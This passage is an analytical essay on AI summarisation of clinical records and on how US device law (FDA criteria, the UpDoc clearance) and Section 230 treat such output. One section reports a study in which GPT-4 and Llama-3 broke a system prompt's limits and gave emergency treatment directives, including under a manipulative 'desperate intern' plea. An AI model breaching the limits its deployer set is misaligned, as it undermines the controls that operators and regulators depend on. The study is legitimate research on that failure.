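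Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, describes the principal as the party who is "socially responsible for what is said". This definition is easier to apply to software, because a company, a hospital or the doctor who signs off the summary can be responsible for a statement that none of them believed or even read. Goffman's roles do not determine which of them should be responsible. But they show that a service can select what goes into the summary without writing any of it, so identifying who wrote the sentences accounts for only part of what the doctor receives.

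### Where the standard can come from

A defender of summarising tools can accept that every summary needs a standard and still deny that the software provides it, since the user's question might. In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) argued that summaries depend on their input, purpose and output, and that evaluation has to take all three into account. According to *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020), purpose is the most important of these, but researchers have given it little attention, a complaint that *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022) repeats.

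Peyrard's theory shows how a question can enter the calculation. It makes the importance of a piece of information proportional to

*d*^α / *k*^β

where *d* is its prominence in the source and *k* is how well the reader already knows it. The exponents α and β set how much each of these counts. With both set to 1, a finding with *d* = 0.04 scores 4 for a surgeon who has barely heard of it (*k* = 0.01) and 0.5 for the cardiologist who reported it (*k* = 0.08). Software can take account of a question by lowering *k* for the topics it asks about. But someone still has to choose α and β, and the formula contains no term for harm.

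A precise question can leave the software less to judge. If the surgeon asks which two of the four findings are most likely to matter, the answer is A and B, but if she asks for the two with the greatest expected harm, it is C and D. She has chosen the standard, though the software still has to estimate that C has a 10% chance of being relevant and a harm of 20. It has much less to estimate if she asks for every passage that mentions the aortic valve. If she only asks for a summary of the file, the software has to decide almost everything.

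Professional conventions can also provide a standard. Before an operation, anaesthetists ask about allergies, heart and lung disease, and earlier problems with anaesthetics. A summary that follows such a checklist applies the profession's priorities, much as laboratory software can apply limits that a hospital has entered. This argument is strong in routine cases, because the profession has fixed the headings in advance and anyone can check whether the summary covers them. It is weaker when a heading has 14 entries and the summary has room for one. Conventions also differ between professions, so a kidney specialist would put the transplant assessment first, and the patient may care most about how soon she can walk.

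The source itself may indicate what matters. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a text into statements, arrange them from main points to details according to the text's own emphasis, and write questions about each. If a summary answers *k* of the *N* questions at one level, its distortion is *N* − *k*. Every question at a level counts equally, so the shortest summary that answers *k* of them keeps the *k* briefest statements, whatever they are about. The relative weights of the levels depend on the task and remain "implicit". The method suits a text whose author had a main point to make. But the patient's file has many authors, who wrote for different purposes over several years, and old blood tests take up more of it than the cardiologist's letter does.

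Another reply is that judging what is relevant differs in kind from judging what to do. The software can decide to keep C and D by estimating only how likely each finding is to matter and how much harm omitting it would cause. It would also have to weigh the pain of waiting, the benefit of a new knee and the patient's wishes before advising the surgeon to postpone the operation. A summary also gives the surgeon more information than a recommendation would. She can combine "severe narrowing" with her own examination and perhaps choose a different anaesthetic, an option that the single word "postpone" would not suggest.

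This reply has a limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can replace any disclosure rule with one that only recommends actions, and achieve the same result. In the court example, the prosecutor could rename the incriminating result "convict" and the clearing result "acquit", and a judge who knew the rule would behave exactly as before. The proof assumes that the sender can predict how the receiver will respond to each message. A surgeon with her own knowledge and several options is harder to predict, so for her there is a real difference between a relevant fact and advice. That difference shrinks as she has fewer options and less information. If the summary has room for one finding, and the surgeon can only approve or postpone and has no time to open the file, mentioning the valve has nearly the same effect as advising her to postpone.

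## Supporting a clinician's judgment or replacing it

American device law lets some software advise doctors without treating it as a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, another product of the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts clinical decision support functions that meet four criteria. FDA explains how it reads them in guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced an almost identical version from 6 January. The guidance binds neither FDA nor the public, but the criteria themselves are law. A function qualifies only if its maker intends it:

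1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements of the body;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
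4. to let that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The second criterion allows software to analyse information as well as display it, whereas software intended to analyse information loses its exemption under the neighbouring provision on medical device data systems. The distinction between passing information along and analysing it therefore cannot determine whether software is exempt here. The exemption depends on what goes into the software, who receives the output and how far that person relies on it.

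### Input, audience and reliance

FDA gives dozens of examples, and some of them form close pairs.

| Criterion | Can meet it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of input | Daily blood chemistry results | Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings |
| 2. Medical information | A radiologist's written report | The scan itself |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | A ranked list of glaucoma treatments for a doctor | An insulin dose for a patient |
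| 4. Independent review | Ranked cancer drugs, with the studies behind the ranking | Ranked depression treatments, without the full studies |

Under the first criterion, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA admits that the two lie on a continuum. One possible justification for the distinction is that, with medical information, a professional or a regulated instrument has already turned the raw signal into a result that doctors understand. This does not explain every case, because software that looks for an irregular heartbeat in the output of an FDA-cleared heart monitor is still a device. FDA's own explanation is mainly that it has regulated such products as devices for many years.

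The last pair in the table shows what independent review requires. Both products rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer product gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that match the patient most closely and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression product does none of this, so FDA counts it as a device. FDA also recommends that makers describe the method, its data and its validation in plain language, and that the output identify any missing data. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot qualify, because the professional would probably not have time for an independent review.

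A language model can meet part of this criterion by linking each statement to a page of the patient's file. The surgeon considering the knee replacement can then open page 23 and confirm that the cardiologist wrote "severe". But the links lead only to pages the model used, so if it overlooked the transplant assessment on page 31, the surgeon won't find it by following them. The model can also explain its recommendation, but it writes the explanation the same way as any other text, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the reasons it gives produced the recommendation.

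### One recommendation instead of a list

In its 2022 guidance, FDA considered software a device if it offered a single, specific solution instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that both statements are missing from the new version.

FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets the criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and FDA can withdraw the policy. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not adopt a broader reading of the criterion, and they consider it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without asking for public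 comment.

The policy does not cover software functions for urgent situations. It covers software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. FDA does not specify a minimum time frame for these predictions. The policy also covers software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon, but not software that does so for acute pain after an injury. Software also falls outside the policy if it uses scans, or genetic data whose relevance nobody has established.

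The condition that only one option is appropriate is harder to apply. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. Doctors can often choose between several acceptable antibiotics, so either FDA reads "only one option" loosely or the software has to eliminate the others. If the software eliminates them, it makes much of the judgment that the third criterion is supposed to leave to the doctor. A doctor who sees only one name cannot tell whether the second choice was almost as good, as they could from a ranked list with reasons.

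Suppose the software tells the surgeon to postpone the knee replacement until a cardiologist has seen the patient. If nobody has examined her heart for two years, most doctors might agree that nothing else is appropriate. If the cardiologist saw her last week, going ahead with a different anaesthetic may also be reasonable. The same advice fits the policy in the first case but not the second, yet the maker has to classify the function before knowing which patients it will be used for.

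### Reading the report and reading the scan

One of the products that benefit from the new policy takes the findings a radiologist has recorded, drafts a summary for the patient's report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the draft. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this product, but it will regulate the software if it also analyses the image to generate the findings or take measurements.

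The line between software that FDA oversees and software that it doesn't makes more sense as a rule about what a doctor can check than as a rule about how much the software interprets. FDA oversees software that only measures a lump on a scan and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Software that proposes a diagnosis from the radiologist's description of the lump can fall outside that oversight, although a diagnosis is a larger conclusion than a measurement. A doctor can check the proposed diagnosis against a paragraph of findings and the relevant guideline, but checking the measurement requires going back to the scan and knowing how to read it.

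Software that works from a radiologist's report can still be a device. If it reads a report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a drug or transfer the patient to a major stroke centre, FDA treats it as a device because the decision is urgent. The policy also doesn't cover the radiology summariser if it bases its diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because its training text mixes medical guidelines with other material. A maker can have the model retrieve and cite current guidelines, but the training text still influences how the model applies them to the patient.

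### The same advice for a patient

The third criterion covers only recommendations to health care professionals. FDA reads that term broadly to include nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists, as long as a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them. The term does not include patients or caregivers, so software that makes recommendations to them meets the definition of a device, even if the advice is sound. Giving the surgeon a list of follow-up options may be an exempt function of the hospital's software, but sending the same list to the patient's phone is a device function.

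The exemption depends on a reader who can review the basis of a recommendation. A surgeon knows what a valve area of 0.8 square centimetres means for an anaesthetic, but most patients do not. A professional licence is an imperfect sign of this ability, since someone who has managed diabetes for 20 years may understand insulin better than a newly certified X-ray technologist. But a regulator can check in advance whether a maker intends a product for licensed professionals, not what each user knows.

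Software for patients does not always need FDA clearance, even when its audience makes it a device. FDA applies its existing policies on mobile medical apps and general wellness products to such software, and it does not enforce the device rules for some low-risk functions.

### Could summarisers escape regulation?

In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, Katherine Goodman, an epidemiologist with a law degree at the University of Maryland, and colleagues called FDA's 2022 guidance, published two months before ChatGPT, an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation. A language model that summarises records produces text, not a prediction or a numerical estimate of disease, so it would not clearly qualify as a device. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* quotes the *JAMA* article at length.

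"AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy" describes errors and inconsistencies in ChatGPT-4's summaries of a small sample of clinical documents. Given the same prompt and the same document, the model produced summaries that listed different conditions. Its summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. When a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, the model added "fever", which could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia. The mistake looks plausible because fever completes a familiar pattern. These examples come from an old model and don't show how often such errors occur.

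EHRIntelligence also reports Goodman's view that FDA would lack clear authority over most of these summarisers unless Congress changed the law. This is broadly right, but existing law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services, after notice and a period for comment, bring a software function back under the device rules by finding it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA's current guidance gives only two examples of exempt patient summaries, and neither involves writing a free-form account of a patient's history. One recommends assessments before a patient leaves hospital, and the other collects possible instructions for care after an operation.

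Goodman and colleagues asked FDA to clarify that some prompts, such as "summarize my patient's history relevant to the risk of ...", turn a summariser into a device. Answering this prompt requires a judgment about what raises the risk, so the summary contains part of a risk assessment. The 2026 guidance moved in the opposite direction. If FDA will tolerate software that calculates a long-term cardiovascular risk for a doctor, it would be odd to regulate a summary that only collects the relevant history. However, software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings is still a device because it supports urgent decisions.

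Nine days after the January revision, Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warned that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They thought most would probably have needed it before. They were cautiously hopeful about the benefits for patients but wanted research on how software presents information to doctors, such as whether bullet points work better than short paragraphs with the key facts in bold, and whether a long list of possible diagnoses leads to unnecessary tests. The fourth criterion does not settle these questions, because a doctor who can trace every recommendation to its source may still miss the important one in a badly arranged summary.

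### Keeping a general model within the criteria

A maker might try to keep a language model outside the device rules by instructing it to stay within their limits. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, using the versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 available in May 2024. They told each model in a prompt that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation, and that it could support a professional but not replace or direct the professional's judgment, for example by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

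The researchers wrote a scenario for each of five specialties. In each, they first requested advice on preventive care, then help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, giving 25 answers per model for each kind of request. The table shows how many answers broke the instructions.

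| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Intern's plea | 20 of 25 (80%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Llama-3 had a clean record on preventive care, but in four of those answers it first displayed device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The plea was meant to trick the models into breaking the rules, but both had broken them more often when the researchers simply described the emergency. A product's maker therefore could not blame these failures on manipulative users.

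The models are now more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study also measured whether the models obeyed a prompt, whereas the legal test for device status is what the maker intends. An occasional forbidden answer does not automatically change that status, but a maker who knows that its product gives emergency directives half the time would find it hard to argue that it does not intend them. The journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), concludes that the results suggest a need for regulation if such models enter formal clinical use.

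Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, including those that broke the instructions. However, their 2024 table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, though it treats neither. GPT-4's advice included the standard emergency drugs, epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone for opioid overdose. Bystanders without medical training give both, so a model that refused to mention them would comply with the prompt, but someone might die as a result. The researchers concluded that prompts alone do not confine a model to an approved purpose, and that the FDA may need a way to authorise general decision support that is not tied to one disease. They also concluded that the criteria need refining for clinicians and bystanders, since no regulatory category yet covers software meant for bystanders.

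### UpDoc and the choice of an insulin dose

Another way to confine a model is to keep it from making the decision. On 23 December, FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, a prescription product that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients can talk to it or type messages. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes it as the first cleared medical software with a language model that patients use directly. FDA's public record mentions a "Conversation Service" and an "UpDoc Agent" but no language model. In September 2026, MedTech Dive still wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". McGuireWoods and MedTech Dive may differ over whether a conversational layer around a conventional dose calculator counts.

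According to the company's summary in FDA's record, the product works as follows:

1. A health care provider enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the doses actually taken, by voice, chat or keypad. A connected monitor can also supply the readings.
3. The software calculates the next dose from the provider's rule. By default, it can change the dose by no more than 20% at a time.
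4. The app gives the patient the new dose, or tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the provider or seek medical attention.

The company states that UpDoc determines its instructions "based solely on a treatment protocol" defined by the provider. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, infers that the conversational part converts what the patient says into structured data and passes the data to the protocol. On this reading, the model serves as the interface and the provider's protocol determines the instructions.

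FDA also restricted future changes. The company may add insulins, languages and ways of entering data without a new application if it follows a plan that FDA has reviewed. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every such change to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always lead to the same dose. The company could not use this plan to let a language model choose the dose.

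The voice interface can cause harm even when the dosing rule is fixed. In a hypothetical example, a provider's rule raises a dose of 20 units by two units when the average of three morning readings exceeds 130 milligrams per decilitre. The patient's readings are 118, 124 and 121, which average 121, so the dose should stay the same. If the interface records "118" as "180", the average becomes about 142, so the software, correctly following the rule, raises the dose to 22 units. The 20% limit would cap any single increase at four units, but too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

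Symptoms require more judgment than numbers do. The company says UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports one that the protocol does not cover, the software locks and directs the patient to medical attention. This safeguard is sensible because it sends unfamiliar cases to a person. But some part of the system has to decide whether "I felt a bit wobbly after lunch" describes a listed symptom, an unlisted one or none. If a language model makes that decision, it interprets the patient's words even though it never calculates a dose.

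FDA did not require a clinical trial. The company tested the software, its security and its ease of use, and compared the product with d-Nav, an earlier dose calculator that patients operate with a keypad. The public documents give no error rate for the voice and chat functions. The clearance shows that FDA will accept the use of conversation to collect data for a fixed protocol, but it is weak evidence that the agency would accept a model that chooses the dose itself.

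UpDoc advises patients, so it could not have used the clinical decision support exemption. FDA's guidance lists a similar insulin calculator as an example of a device. UpDoc would therefore have been a device whether the model was the interface or the decision-maker, but the model's role affected how the company could show that the device was safe. Testers can use a fixed rule to work out the correct dose in advance, just as they can use a preset specification for converting data to work out the correct output. If the model chose doses freely, experts would first need to agree on the correct doses.

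### Grading independence and harm separately

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, proposes assessing risk on two scales. The first describes what the software does, from providing non-directive information (such as a cardiovascular risk score), to providing information that directs action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second describes the harm, from limited to severe, that could follow if someone relied on an incorrect output.

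The second scale separates functions that rank similarly on the first. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), among functions that only provide information, FDA places advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice about adjusting long-acting insulin, or about going to an emergency department with chest pain, high on it. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

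FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and looks at the substance of an output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This approach handles summaries better than the third criterion does. For example, "severe narrowing of the aortic valve" could count as directive for a surgeon with few options, even though the phrase contains no recommendation.

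A conversation can also move along the scale, starting with general facts about valve disease and ending with instructions about a patient's medicines, so FDA would assess the course that a realistic conversation might take. When software decides whether someone needs urgent care, FDA would count needless referrals as errors, as well as missed emergencies. Sending every patient to hospital would avoid missed emergencies but cause anxiety, unnecessary treatment and a loss of trust.

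The audience still matters here, but no longer as a cut-off. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risks, because patients may be less able to judge an output. The agency asks a similar question about generalists who use software in a specialist's field. The law firm thinks this resembles the independent-review criterion, though the two frameworks do not match exactly.

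The first scale, independence, measures how many chances a person has to catch an error, but not how often the software makes one. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for device makers that combines the probability of harm with its severity, and argues that harm becomes more probable as oversight decreases. That is true if everything else stays the same, but an accurate autonomous system could harm fewer patients than an inaccurate one whose supervisor approves almost everything.

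FDA proposes to address accuracy through testing modeled on how medicine assesses doctors. Makers would first run the finished product through a large set of standard cases, then confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten areas for the first stage. One is whether the product stays within its purpose when users try to trick it or when a conversation drifts, which is similar to what Weissman and colleagues examined. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, so a product could not pass by declining every emergency question. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

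Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies several gaps. FDA does not explain how the grid relates to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each part of it would require. The grid also does not help determine whether a function is a device, so a maker of summarising software would still have to answer that question under the four criteria before the grid applied to its product.

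The agency asked for comments by 19 October 2026 and left open whether it would need new legal powers. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, which could take some time. Covington notes that FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual clearances, so decisions such as the one on UpDoc have more influence than their short public summaries suggest.

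## Third-party content and contribution to it in US platform law

Protection under Section 230, the US platform liability statute, depends on who provided the information, whereas a software exemption under US device law depends partly on whether a professional can check the output. Section 230's central clause, (c)(1), protects an online service only for information from "another information content provider". If a customer posts a false accusation on a review site, the injured business can sue the customer but not the site, even if the site's staff read the review before publishing it.

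Section 230 protects far more than conduits. *Zeran v. America Online*, an influential appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", including decisions to withdraw or alter content. In *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, the law professor Goldman repeats a standing objection to courts that reserve the section for "conduits" or "neutral tools". A service can therefore select, trim and arrange other people's words without becoming liable for them. A summary is harder to classify because its words may no longer be other people's.

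### Two definitions that pull apart

Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017) reproduces two relevant definitions from the statute. Under (f)(3), an information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. Under (f)(4), an "access software provider" supplies tools that perform at least one listed function, such as to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A third definition, (f)(2), includes these software providers among the services that (c)(1) protects. Senator Warner's office reprints that definition in a bill to reform the section.

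The list in (f)(4) includes five of the six operations, by name or by a close equivalent: forwarding, converting ("translate"), retrieving ("search"), ranking ("organize") and summarising ("digest"). It does not include the sixth, recommending a course of action. The maker of a summarising tool can argue that Congress expected protected services to digest content, so digesting cannot end the protection. Someone injured by a summary can reply that whoever writes a new half-page of text is at least partly responsible for creating it.

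The two definitions can be reconciled. The first determines whose information a statement is, and the second helps determine which companies can claim protection. A search company can then be a protected service for the newspaper article it links to and a content provider for the summary above the link. This reading still gives the word "digest" an effect, because the company keeps its protection for the article, but it does little to protect the summary itself. The word is weak evidence that Congress meant to protect summaries written by machines, because Congress did not define it and internet users in 1996 also used it for a bundle of mailing-list messages, which might not contain a single new sentence.

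The Supreme Court discussed the question but did not decide it in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Islamic State attackers had killed a student in Paris, and the student's family sued over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, that such content goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and that it is not protected. He asked the lawyers to assume he was right and moved on to recommendations.

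Gorsuch treated the list in (f)(4) as the outer limit of the protection. A poem clearly falls outside that limit, but a summary is arguably a digest, so each side can cite his remark. The remark also has no legal force. The Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230 because it had just ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that a similar claim failed under anti-terrorism law.

### The material contribution test

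Lower courts have mostly used a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals decided in 2008. The website matched people with a spare room to people who needed one. As Baughman explains in *Defamation by chatbot*, it required users to choose answers from drop-down menus. The questions covered their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and housing groups argued that asking these questions broke discrimination law.

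The court held that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had done so by requiring the answers and using them to match people, but it kept its protection for an open comment box where users could write whatever they liked. The court also said that a website can correct a user's spelling or trim a post for length and stay protected, as long as the edit has nothing to do with the illegality. A website that deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses that protection because its edit creates the libel.

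The first step in applying the test is to identify what makes the output unlawful, which for defamation means a false and damaging statement. The second is to determine whether the source already contained that element or the service introduced it.

### Four outputs from the same sources

Suppose a search service has two pages about a roofer. One is a customer's review: "Paid a $4,000 deposit on 3 March. They never came back." The roofer finished the job, so the customer is lying. The other is a bankruptcy court's record of the roofer stating on 17 February that it could not pay its debts.

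| Output | Text on the screen | What the service added | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted snippet | "They never came back." | The selection | Protected |
| Faithful paraphrase | A customer says the roofer kept a $4,000 deposit and did no work | The wording | Probably protected, but unsettled |
| Synthesis | The roofer took a $4,000 deposit two weeks after telling a court it could not pay its debts | The connection between two facts | Doubtful |
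| Hallucination | The roofer settled a fraud suit with the state attorney general | The whole claim | Not protected |

American courts have protected search engines from liability even for snippets that misled readers. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google for $19.2 trillion because a search result displayed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The source document listed several court cases, and the offence was from someone else's case. Nobody had written that he committed it; the false impression came from where Google's software cut the text. The Sixth Circuit still ruled for Google, treating the cut as ordinary automated editing. The ruling is generous to Google, but every word in the snippet came from the document.

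A faithful paraphrase also passes the material contribution test, because the customer made the accusation and the service only reworded it. The roofer can still sue the customer. But courts use that test to interpret the word "development", and (f)(3) also covers "creation". A court could hold that a language model creates every sentence it writes, which would make even a perfect paraphrase the service's own content. No court appears to have decided this for a language model's summary. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the treatment of tools that summarise content an issue of first impression.

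Small changes can make a paraphrase unfaithful. Dropping "a customer says" turns one person's complaint into a statement of fact, and replacing "a deposit" with "deposits" turns one incident into a pattern. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two suits of this type. The plaintiffs claim that a model's summaries of published documents overstated the allegations in them, not that the model invented everything. Newspapers often face the same complaint. Under the test, the source's author would remain responsible for the original allegation, and the service would be responsible for the exaggeration.

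Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose a third page reports that the customer later withdrew the complaint, and the summary leaves this out. Trimming for length is a normal editorial function, but this omission changes what readers believe about the roofer. The closest precedent is *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), about a company that sold background reports. The plaintiffs alleged that the company removed the outcomes of criminal charges and substituted its own bare summaries. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals let those claims proceed because the company's own changes had allegedly made the records misleading. If other courts follow this decision, a summary could lose its protection because of what it omits, even if every statement in it is true.

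The precedents are more divided on a synthesis that no source states. If both pages about the roofer give accurate dates, the synthesis is true, and a defamation claim fails even without Section 230. The protection matters if the customer misremembered the date and actually paid in January. That error is harmless on the review page, but the service makes it damaging by combining it with the bankruptcy record, because together they suggest that the roofer took money for work it knew it could not do.

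In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit protected a simpler kind of synthesis, the star rating that Yelp calculates from its users' scores. Anyone with the scores can recompute the average, and it adds no claim about what the business did. By contrast, Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) covers a ruling that treated the data company LiveRamp as the content provider of the dossiers it sells. The sentence about the roofer is closer to a dossier than to an average, because the combination is what makes it damaging.

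The hallucinated settlement is the easiest case because clause (c)(1) covers only information from somebody else, and nobody else ever stated that the roofer settled a fraud suit. A company's argument that its model learned every word from other people's texts would apply equally to a newspaper reporter, who is still the source of what they write.

### Ranking as publishing and as speech

Courts long treated ranking as part of publishing other people's content. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit protected Facebook from liability for algorithms that had suggested Hamas content to users. That year, the Ninth Circuit protected a website operator from liability for group recommendations and notifications in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the Second Circuit's reasoning to the legal treatment of a newspaper editor,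 who decides where a story goes without becoming its author.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit broke with this approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the recommendation, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech.

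The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided less than two months earlier. There, trade groups for large platforms challenged Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms could filter and prioritise posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the platform's expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own information under Section 230.

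When a state tries to regulate a feed, the company argues that the ranking is its own protected expression. That position is awkward when a grieving parent sues over the same feed, because the company then argues that the result is someone else's content.

The two positions can be combined. An editor who chooses letters to publish expresses a view about which ones deserve readers, but each letter remains its writer's statement. Section 230 protects online services from liability for content like the letters, and the First Amendment protects the editor's choice of them. *Moody* did not interpret Section 230, and its majority expressly left aside feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. The Third Circuit was therefore extending the decision when it relied on it, and the feed in its case may have been one of those the majority left aside.

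The letters-page reply is strongest when the harm comes from what a letter states. If a search service ranks the false review of the roofer first, the lie is still the customer's. The ranking suggests only that the service considers the review relevant, which is not defamatory, so *Anderson* would do little to help the roofer. The reply is weaker when a plaintiff objects to the platform's choice of audience, as the girl's mother did. The video's content made it dangerous, but TikTok chose to show it to a child who had not asked for it.

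That last fact mattered to the Third Circuit, which noted that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos if the girl had found this one through the search function. Even under *Anderson*, then, answering a query is legally safer for a service than making an unprompted recommendation. A language model that chooses three passages to answer a question falls between the two, because the user asked for an answer but did not choose the passages.

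### What courts have decided about generative AI

Four rulings from the federal trial court for the Northern District of California have drawn a fairly consistent line.

| Case | What the platform's software did | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X* (December 2024) | Moderated users' content | Applied |
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Optimised the appearance of scam advertisements | Did not end the case |
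| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Wrote text and made images for scam advertisements | Did not end the case |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Amplified scam advertisements | Applied |

The last two cases are the most informative pair because the same judge decided them on the same day and both involved schemes to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck*, investors said they had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for investment groups. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes an advertisement in which Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the television programme *Shark Tank*, appeared to promote a group that shared stock tips.

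According to the investors, the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images around an advertiser's message. A scammer might enter a promise of huge weekly returns and receive several advertisements that repeat the promise in new language. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools needed the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Whether Meta's contribution was material remained a question of fact. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg dismissed the claim because the scammers alone had written them.

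Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one reading of *Bouck* in which verbatim copies of other people's material keep their protection but anything new that a model writes is unprotected. A faithful paraphrase would then be unprotected too. But the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements, so the ruling does not necessarily cover a paraphrase that adds nothing false.

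The Northern District of California decided *Bouck*. The docket entry in Law360's *Bouck et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* and Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) both name that court, but Baran, Kim and Halberstadter mistakenly place the case in the Central District.

But on 11 June 2026, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, and that argument brought their case within the 1998 statute. Another judge dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, on the same ground in July. The March ruling on Section 230 came from one trial judge, so other courts may find it persuasive but need not follow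 it.

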